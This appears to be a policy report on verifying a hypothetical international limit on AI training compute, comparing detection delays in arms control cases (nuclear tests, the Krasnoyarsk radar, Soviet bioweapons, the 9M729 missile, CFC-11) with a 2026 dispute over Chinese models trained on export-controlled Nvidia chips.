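Paul Nitze turned Iklé's concern into a standard. He led the American delegation when talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles began in 1981. The talks produced the INF Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up this class of missile. At the Senate hearings on the treaty, Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

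The standard does not require inspectors to catch everything. In a December 1987 speech, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union could hide a missile somewhere on its territory. But it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. According to a press report, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he told senators that a secret force would therefore become less reliable every year.

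This reasoning does not apply well to AI. A developer can test a secret model in the building where it keeps the weights, and the weights do not deteriorate. A secret model loses value only because newer models overtake it.

Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition at the 1992 hearings on the START treaty and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. After-the-fact evidence suits this second purpose. If a developer has exceeded a compute threshold by five per cent in each of its last four training runs, an auditor can find the pattern in old logs, and the delay does little harm even if the audit takes a year.

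### The IAEA's timeliness goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has gone furthest in defining "in time" numerically. Its inspectors check that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. The agency starts from the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It then estimates the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the other components.

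The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these figures:

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

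The agency uses the goals to decide how often to inspect. It can inspect less often in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the same conversion times.

The American nuclear physicist Thomas Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, finds the estimate of 7–10 days reasonable because the Los Alamos laboratory made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But a detection goal of one month then allows a state to finish the parts before inspectors notice that the metal is missing. Even detection within ten days would leave far too little time for diplomacy, because the parts would be ready before the agency's staff could write their report or its board could refer the case to the UN Security Council.

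An AI inspectorate could similarly base its inspection intervals on how long a known cluster needs to complete a banned run. The hypothetical run on 10,000 H100s, for example, is over the legal limit for the last 208 of its 231 days. At the same efficiency, that period would fall to 21 days with 100,000 chips and to about two days with a million, although a cluster that large would probably lose more time to coordination. Monthly sampling is adequate for the smallest of these clusters, but the largest would require continuous monitoring.

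### Breakout, and a condition for responding in time

Breakout is a rapid attempt to gain a prohibited capability using permitted facilities. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, uses the word for a state that takes over its own inspected uranium enrichment plant and reconfigures it to make weapons-grade material. Older gaseous diffusion plants typically needed months to reach full production after such a change, while centrifuge plants need hours, so a better civilian technology removed most of the warning time. In AI, breakout would mean that a member uses chips it lawfully owns for a banned training run and counts on finishing before anyone can stop it.

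Nitze's standard can be written as a condition:

D + R < T

D is the detection delay, R is the response time, and T is the time from the violation to decisive use. After decisive use, other parties can no longer deny the violator the main benefit of the violation. People will disagree about T because they disagree about which use of a model is decisive. For a developer that wants help with its own research, decisive use could begin on the day training ends, or earlier. An army might need another six months after training to build the model into its operations.

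The table applies the condition to the imaginary run, which crosses the limit on day 23. It assumes that other states need 60 days to respond and that the developer releases the model as soon as training ends. T is 208 days if the finished model is decisive at once and 388 days if the violator needs another 180 days to make use of it.

| Other states discover the run | D (days) | D + R (days) | Days to spare if T = 208 | Days to spare if T = 388 |
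|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training, on day 80 | 57 | 117 | 91 | 271 |
| At release, on day 231 | 208 | 268 | −60 | 120 |
| One year after release | 573 | 633 | −425 | −245 |

Discovery on day 80 leaves enough time to respond under either assumption. But by the time the others stop the run on day 140, it has used about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the legal limit. They would also have to make the developer delete its saved copies of the weights, or the developer would keep a banned model.

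Discovery at release is too late if the finished model gives a decisive advantage immediately. If the army needs six more months to benefit from the model and the weights are in one guarded data centre, the other states have four months to spare. They lose that margin if the developer has published the weights. Discovery a year after release is early enough only if the model takes at least 21 months to deliver its main benefit.

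The response may take longer than sixty days. Roberts notes that American allies often find it more convenient to dispute US evidence than to join in penalties. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They write that states have historically not demanded special inspections of a suspected violator if a great power protected it. They propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so nobody has to make an accusation first. This would shorten both detection and response times.

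An agreement can also make T longer by setting an earlier point at which a state is in violation. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that waiting until a model has a catastrophic ability may leave no time to intervene. She proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow or pause specified work when those signs appear. A state that continued that work would be in violation before it had a dangerous model.

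### What a month of delay costs

AI is improving so quickly that the same delay matters more each year. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely in software. That is about a tenfold increase each year. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours. On the same trend, they would reach about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

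The pace used to be slower. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days, but the comparison is rough because METR has since added harder tasks. A doubling time of 210 days means an increase by a factor of only 3.3 in a year.

At the current rate, the length of task that AI models can complete grows by almost half while governments spend two months agreeing on a response, and about fifteenfold between a model's release and a response 14 months later. By then, the violator may have used the banned model to build several better ones, and deleting the original would take away very little. Task length is only a rough guide to what is at stake, since nobody knows how much military or economic power a tenfold increase in it brings.

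Inspection rules for AI become outdated as fast as AI abilities change. Andersson Sundén et al. point out that the 1997 procedures for inspecting chemical weapons still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI abilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

### Information without warning

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies the arms control standard to AI training. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a compute threshold in advance and let the other monitor it. The agreement is meant to protect both countries from surprise while allowing development to continue. If such a regime detects a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, he writes, it "provides information, not a warning". He therefore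 wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance that rise in steps from closer inspection to loss of market access.

Daley is right about published weights. His phrase is too strong for a model that is still on one company's servers, because the other parties may have time to act before the violator gets most of the benefit. Late information can also justify a penalty and show inspectors what they missed.

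His proposal works only if both countries expect AI development to continue and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead did bring a permanent advantage, the country in front would have no reason to accept monitoring that warned its rival. Late detection does the most damage when a short lead is decisive, which is also when the leader is least likely to sign an agreement. If both sides are willing to sign, they believe that leads fade, and late detection does them less harm.

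### Inspection games

Game theorists have modelled arms control inspections since the 1960s. In the simplest version, an inspector decides whether to inspect and a developer decides whether to cheat, without knowing the other's choice. If the inspector always came, the developer wouldn't cheat and the visits would seem a waste of money. But the developer would gain by cheating if the visits stopped, so both sides act unpredictably.

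Let c be the cost of an inspection and A the harm that it can still avert if it finds a violation. In equilibrium, the developer cheats with probability

v = c / A

The developer cheats just often enough to make inspections worth their cost. Suppose an inspection costs 1 unit. If it comes early enough to avert 80 units of harm, the developer cheats 1.25 per cent of the time. If the developer has already copied the model and the inspection can avert only 5 units, the rate rises to 20 per cent. If the inspection can avert less than 1 unit, the inspector stops inspecting and the developer cheats every time. Late inspections therefore prevent less harm after a violation and also lead to more violations.

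The result assumes that the inspector can skip a visit whenever it seems pointless. If a treaty commits inspectors in advance to visiting often enough, cheating is no longer worthwhile, so writing the schedule into the agreement is safer than leaving it to each year's budget.

*Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 American report on short-notice inspections, adds that verification affects the value of cheating as well as the chance of detection. A developer that fears visits to its main data centre might spread a banned training run over several small sites with slower connections between them. The run would then take longer, which would give other states more time to respond even if inspectors never found those sites.

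### The price of access

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states often don't insist on early detection, despite its advantages. In Daley's account of their work, a state needs to see enough of its rival's facilities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. This problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work happen in the same building.

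AI data centres have this problem because a cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces in the same week. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed under the limit could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and how its best laboratory organises training. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to share less, the other side becomes less certain, and opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. Better analytical tools don't necessarily help, because they also extract more secrets from the same data.

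After-the-fact evidence has an advantage that Daley does not discuss. A government might hand over year-old logs more willingly than it would allow live monitoring, since old logs reveal less about what its laboratories are doing now. But Daley warns that a state has to consider what rivals could later infer from stored data with better tools, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks. He would rather design monitoring so that inspectors learn whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. He says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.

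### When a late response is early enough

Nitze's standard covers only significant violations, and some people expect that most violations of an AI agreement would bring a lead too small or too brief to matter. Rivals may catch up quickly. If other states discovered the imaginary run when the model was released and took 60 days to suspend the limit, a rival with 100,000 H100s could complete an equal run in another 23 days. The violator would be ahead for less than three months. Unless the violator could do something irreversible in that time, discovery at release would be soon enough.

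A violator's lead would last much longer if the other members kept to the agreement. At the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimates, a developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP would need about two years to match a model trained with ten times as much compute. To keep leads short, an agreement would need a clause that lets the other members exceed the limit too as soon as they establish a violation.

Matching the violator restores the balance between states, as Iklé's restorative measures were meant to do. But it does not protect against a model that its developers cannot control, and a second such model would add to the danger. An agreement meant mainly to prevent loss of control therefore has to stop the first model before it is finished.

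A developer that is three months ahead could also extend its lead if its model speeds up AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks this is more likely than he did before METR's recent report on AI research, because better AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting a shortage of computing power for experiments. He still thinks such a shortage is plausible later, and that runaway acceleration is far from inevitable. Nobody can yet say whether a three-month lead will be trivial or decisive when an agreement comes into force.

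*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, rivals would disrupt the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centres, rather than wait to see whether it succeeded. The paper says the expectation of this would deter the attempt. Sabotage could be much faster than a treaty procedure because it needs no vote. But it requires a target, so rivals have to discover the project before the developer finishes the model and copies it elsewhere.

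They would also have to act on early evidence, which is the least reliable kind. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of up to five per cent in its statistical checks on nuclear material. Monthly checks of 200 data centres at that rate could produce 120 false alarms a year. An inspectorate can resolve a false alarm with a second visit and a few weeks' delay, but a government that bombs a data centre because of one may start a war.

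## The treaty record: five cases of detection after the fact

States have often discovered treaty violations late, and their options for responding by then have varied enormously. Five cases cover much of the range: nuclear tests, a Soviet radar in Siberia, the Soviet biological weapons programme, a Russian cruise missile, and the illegal production of a gas that destroys ozone. These cases cannot give a success rate, because they are few and leave out both violations that stayed secret and those that governments considered but dropped for fear of discovery. They are more useful for showing which features of a violation make late evidence worth having.

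### Nuclear tests: three inspections or seven

Monitors of a nuclear test ban have nothing to detect until a bomb goes off. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began to negotiate a ban in 1958, they argued mostly about how sure anyone could be afterwards that a test had taken place. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and proposed a network of 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with a history of the talks.

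Small underground tests were hard to identify because they can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. New American data then suggested that the Geneva experts had badly understated the difficulty of telling tests from earthquakes. That conclusion turned out to be wrong, but disagreements grew when the Americans and British raised it in late 1959. Critics also pointed out that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but as Daley explains, its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

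In the early 1960s the United States usually demanded 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. Kennedy then wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the American negotiator had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. Kennedy added that he had hoped the Soviet Union would make a matching concession. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States made its final reduction, to seven inspections, in February 1963.

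That April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve". Their joint letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), mentions spreading a quota of inspections over several years as a possible compromise. It also describes an impasse, because Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and settle the details later, while the Western governments thought nobody could agree on a number before knowing how the inspections would work.

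Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley observes that neither came from a technical expert. If 20 inspections would have covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were roughly 100 of them a year. If inspectors had picked tremors at random and always recognised a test site, they would have had a 7 per cent chance of finding a single secret test with seven inspections, and a 3 per cent chance with three. If a country had carried out ten secret tests in a year, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 52 per cent with seven inspections and 26 per cent with three. Real inspectors would have done better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but the choice between three and seven inspections still mattered much more for catching a long series of tests than for catching one.

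American officials disagreed about whether this was good enough. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an imperfect system because the risk of being caught would discourage cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, concluded that the United States would face a greater risk without the ban.

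Khrushchev ended the argument on 15 July 1963 by withdrawing his offer of inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. In his memoirs, he explained that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need inspectors. They left underground tests legal, and these became routine. States could strike a similar bargain on AI and ban only training at sites that outsiders can already watch.

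The earlier pause in testing shows how long a response can take even when nobody has to prove a violation and the obvious response is to resume testing. The three countries had stopped testing in late 1958 under an informal moratorium, which the Soviet Union openly broke on 1 September 1961. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring.

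### North Korea's tests and the modern network

In 1996, states agreed on a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. It is still not in force, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs its monitoring network. The full design has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about 90 per cent of them were running when CTBTO published *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test*. A group of scientists did much of the groundwork. Daley notes that they spent two decades developing and testing ideas before negotiators used them. He thinks AI governance needs the same kind of joint testing, in much shorter cycles.

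The CTBTO's monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The first, on 9 October 2006, was small, and only 60 per cent of the network was running, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. The CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* reports that more than 60 seismic stations detected the 2009 test, 94 detected the 2013 test, and over 100 monitoring facilities of all kinds detected the 2017 test. In 2013, member states had the data before North Korea announced the test.

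Seismic waves prove that something exploded, but not that the explosion was nuclear. For North Korea's 2006 test, that proof came two weeks later, when a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, picked up traces of the radioactive gas xenon-133. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* likewise says that the largest of the country's six explosions could be classified as nuclear only after radioactivity was detected in the air. An AI inspectorate could similarly know that a large computation took place without knowing what it was.

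Other states easily detected North Korea's nuclear tests in time to respond. North Korea announced the first one six days in advance, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days after it. Five more tests followed. Nobody could take back what North Korea's engineers had learned from each explosion, and the sanctions did not persuade the government to give up its weapons.

This is weak evidence about whether detection deters, since North Korea had never signed the test ban and wanted the world to know it had a bomb. Detection would similarly be less likely to deter a government that trains a banned AI model to impress its rivals than one that needs secrecy.

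### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It let each country build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep inland could help guide a nationwide defence. In the summer of 1983, American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

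The treaty protected this source of evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list the treaty among the bilateral agreements that made surveillance by satellites and similar national systems legitimate. In their database, all ten clauses against interfering with such surveillance and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties. The researchers would like a multilateral AI treaty to include this kind of protection, which would be new.

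Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Satellite photographs could show where the radar was and which way it faced, but the exemption depended on its purpose, and the two governments argued about that for years. The same dispute could arise under an AI agreement that limited training but exempted clusters used for inference, because a violator caught with a large unexplained cluster would say it was serving customers.

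American members of Congress visited the site in September 1987 and found it unfinished. The Soviet Union stopped construction the next month. In 1988 the United States announced that it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. Moscow agreed to dismantle it in September 1989, and a month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. It was demolished in the early 1990s.

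The radar never went into service, so the United States denied the Soviet Union practically all of its military benefit. The response took six years from the first photographs, but it still came in time because the radar took so long to build and could not track anything while it was half-built. The imaginary training run would have been finished in eight months. The politics were also unusually favourable, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted agreements with the West and had little reason to defend a project he had inherited.

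### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the three states that formally keep the treaty's documents, also committed the largest violation. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that did weapons work under the cover of civilian biotechnology, before the convention took effect in 1975.

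The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government raised suspicions the following year, but it could not get investigators to the city, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

Proof came from insiders such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western intelligence services had believed. Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's most senior officials, left for the United States in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged that the programme had continued in violation of the convention. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped the locations of the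 Sverdlovsk victims and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

Counting from 1975, other governments took 14 years to become confident of the violation, and they needed a defector. Tens of thousands of people had worked on the programme. A secret training run might involve only a few dozen, so a defector like Pasechnik could take even longer to come forward. Pasechnik's information was still useful in 1989 because the Soviet programme was still running, but a secret training run would be over much sooner.

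Though the discovery came late, it led the United States and Britain to press Moscow privately, and in 1992 Russia agreed to allow visits to suspected sites. The United States later helped pay to dismantle a large anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, in newly independent Kazakhstan. But the visits ended in the mid-1990s without reaching the Russian defence ministry's own laboratories, and the US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme.

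Even full access would not have settled the matter. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, as the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in work that Daley discusses, and the plant around it may contain valuable trade secrets unrelated to weapons. This is one reason the convention still has no inspectorate, along with disputes over biodefence and export controls. Inspectors who destroy a factory and its stockpile also cannot be sure that nobody kept a few vials of bacteria, which would be enough to restart production elsewhere.

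### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left to make sure none carried an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and both countries then relied on their own intelligence.

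Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how he believed Russia had hidden the violation. Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile ground launcher. Either series of tests might have passed as legal, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a prohibited distance from a mobile launcher.

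A developer could hide a training run in a similar way. It could train a model to just below the compute threshold, move the weights to another cluster and continue there, so that each stage looked like a separate, permitted run. An auditor would have to recognise that both stages had trained the same model. The definition of a training run would also have to include all the computation used to train the model, wherever it took place.

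The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, roughly six years after the tests began. Russia denied it, first asking which missile the Americans meant and later insisting that the 9M729's range was under 500 kilometres. American officials would not publish much of their evidence for fear of exposing its sources, which made it harder to convince others. By 2017, the United States was reporting that Russia had deployed the missile. NATO's foreign ministers did not jointly endorse the accusation until December 2018.

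The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own about two weeks later. In Iklé's terms, this was a restorative response. Russia kept its missile, and in October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing it at Ukrainian targets.

Russia could have scrapped the 9M729 as easily as the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their missiles after 1987, so the physical recoverable share was close to 100 per cent. The actual share was zero because nobody could make Russia give the missile up. Sanctions and diplomatic pressure over five years had not been enough, and an attack on the launchers would have meant war with a nuclear power. Other states could be just as helpless if a great power kept a banned AI model on its own servers, even if they knew which building it was in.

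### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere, it releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to end production of such gases by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. Emissions continued legally because old foam and cooling equipment hold a large store of the gas, known as the bank, which leaks for decades. Monitors therefore expected a slow decline, and a new illegal source would show up only as a departure from that decline.

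The decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. Researchers had to rule out innocent explanations, such as a change in the air currents that carry the gas to the altitudes where sunlight breaks it down. By 2016 they were presenting the puzzle at conferences but had not settled on an answer. In May 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

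They had two pieces of evidence besides the slower decline. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 had begun to coincide with high readings of industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from the bank were an unlikely explanation, because the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years.

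Montzka and colleagues estimated the increase at 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25 per cent, but warned that changes in the atmosphere might account for up to half of it. The size of the violation was therefore much less certain than its existence.

A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern mainland China, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest because many regions have no suitable monitoring stations nearby, and they could not identify the factories responsible from atmospheric measurements. Earlier reports by journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had pointed to Chinese foam makers, according to the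 University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties, as HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports. China had already begun its own inspections in late 2018. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, by Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, reported this result in February 2021. So did the *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, by Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, which the parties to the protocol had requested.

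| Quantity | Thousand tonnes a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Global emissions, average for 2002–2012 | 54 ± 3 | Montzka and colleagues, 2018 |
| Global emissions, average for 2014–2016 | 67 ± 3 | Montzka and colleagues, 2018 |
| Rise in eastern mainland China, 2008–2012 to 2014–2017 | 7.0 ± 3.0 | Rigby and colleagues |
| Global emissions in 2019 | 52 ± 10 | Montzka and colleagues, 2021 |
| Global fall from 2018 to 2019 | 18 ± 6 | Montzka and colleagues, 2021 |
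| Fall in eastern China, 2014–2017 to 2019 | 10 ± 3 | Chipperfield and colleagues |

In a statement from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado Boulder, Stephen Montzka, who led the global measurements, called the episode a major test that the protocol appeared to have passed. The 2021 papers attribute the fall in CFC-11 emissions mainly to stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere. That is probably right, but some producers may have been cutting back before the discovery became public. In eastern China, emissions of two chemicals associated with CFC-11 production had started to fall earlier, with CFC-12 dropping suddenly in around 2016 and carbon tetrachloride in around 2017. Chinese inspectors also found much less illegal production than the atmospheric measurements implied.

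Stopping production did not remove the gas already produced. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that illegal production added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes to emissions by 2019. Another 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes may have been stored, mostly in new foam, and will leak out over the coming decades. The damage was still modest. The extra emissions up to 2019 delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica.

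Acting sooner would have helped, but not by much. Montzka and colleagues estimated in 2021 that excess emissions were 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2018, and every million tonnes delays global recovery by about three years. Each further year of violation therefore delayed recovery by about three to six weeks. The treaty could tolerate a five-year delay in detection because it was meant to limit a total that builds up slowly.

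It also helped that the violators were companies, because the Chinese government could close an illegal plant without giving up anything it valued much. An AI agreement might work just as well against a company that trained a banned model without its government's approval. If the government had ordered the training, the Soviet weapons programme would be a better guide to its behaviour.

### Which features banned training shares

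The speed of detection does not explain these outcomes. Other governments knew of North Korea's tests within hours but recovered nothing. The United States recovered almost everything in the Krasnoyarsk radar case, although it took six years to get the Soviet Union to agree to dismantle the radar. Three other features explain more.

| Violation | Can outsiders see it? | Can they undo it? | Is one violation enough to matter? |
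|---|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear test | Yes, almost at once | No, the knowledge remains | Yes, for a new nuclear power |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes, during construction | Yes | Not by itself |
| Soviet biological weapons | Hardly, except through accidents | Only in part | Possibly |
| 9M729 missile | The flights, but not clearly the breach | Yes, if the owner agrees | Not much, until deployed in numbers |
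| CFC-11 production | Yes, after several years | Future emissions only | No |
| Banned AI training | In part, and more after public release | Only while the copies are under control | It depends on the model |

Evidence of explosions and CFC-11 emissions crosses borders, so other countries can measure it without the violator's help. A training run produces no comparable evidence, although Daley considers a large one a fairly visible industrial event. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. In this respect, banned training most resembles the 9M729 missile case, in which other governments could observe the activity but had to argue about what it meant. If the developer kept the model for internal use, the case would be more like the biological weapons programme, which outsiders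 might never have understood without defectors.

Prohibited training would be harder to reverse than the construction of a radar. A radar stands in one place and works only when complete. Model weights are more like bacterial cultures, since a small hidden copy is enough to start again. The staff would also remember which training methods had worked, much as North Korea's engineers kept what they had learned from their tests. Even deleting every copy of the weights would therefore leave the developer better prepared to train another model than before.

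**Harm from a single violation.** The harm from CFC-11 depends on the total tonnage emitted, and no single factory could cause much of it. Some AI violations would be similar. If a treaty set its compute threshold far below the scale at which models become dangerous, a training run slightly over the limit would do little harm, and other states could correct it a year later. But a single run far above the limit might produce a model that changes the military balance or that nobody can control, and evidence that took five years to gather would then come too late.

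Negotiators have some influence over which kind of violation they will face. With a low threshold, the first breach is further from a dangerous model, so late evidence is more likely to arrive in time. But inspectors then have many more training runs to check, and a determined violator can still go from compliance to a dangerous model in a single run.

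## A current test: Chinese models and export-controlled Nvidia chips

A 2026 dispute over Chinese AI models is the closest thing so far to a late discovery of banned training. American officials said that Chinese developers had used Nvidia chips that the United States bars them from buying. Technical evidence followed, months after some of the models had gone online. There was no treaty to violate, and it is still unclear whether anyone broke a law, but the case provides real dates to use in place of those assumed for the hypothetical training run.

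### The export rule and the ways around it

The United States has controlled exports of advanced computing chips since 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. Its rules bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese firms. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, which includes the H100. A memo in May 2026 reaffirmed the ban, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

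The ban was much less effective against Chinese firms that bought chips abroad. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how companies such as Alibaba could buy Blackwell servers through subsidiaries outside China, because officials did not consistently trace buyers to their parent companies. The gap opened after the Trump administration revised the export rules in May 2025. Officials worried that these purchases had been legal, although in principle shipments to companies headquartered in China required a licence. By June 2026 officials had new guidance to close the gap, but the chips may already have moved.

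A developer could also rent the chips. The bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network did not count as an export. Until November 2026, American controls therefore did not stop a data centre in another country from giving a Chinese firm remote access to chips the firm could not have imported, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

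Whether a training run was legal could depend on how the developer got access to the chips. Smuggling them into China was illegal, but renting them in Thailand was apparently allowed, and the same training run would produce an identical model either way.

### The accusation against Moonshot

DeepSeek released the models V4-Flash and V4-Pro in April 2026. By mid-June, a panel of US government agencies had approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July and said the model trailed only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

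On 22 July, about a week after the launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. He wrote on X that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The GB300 is a Blackwell product. ChinaTechNews notes that he published no evidence, and that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did call open models like Kimi "excellent" and argue that shutting China out would only push it to build its own technology.

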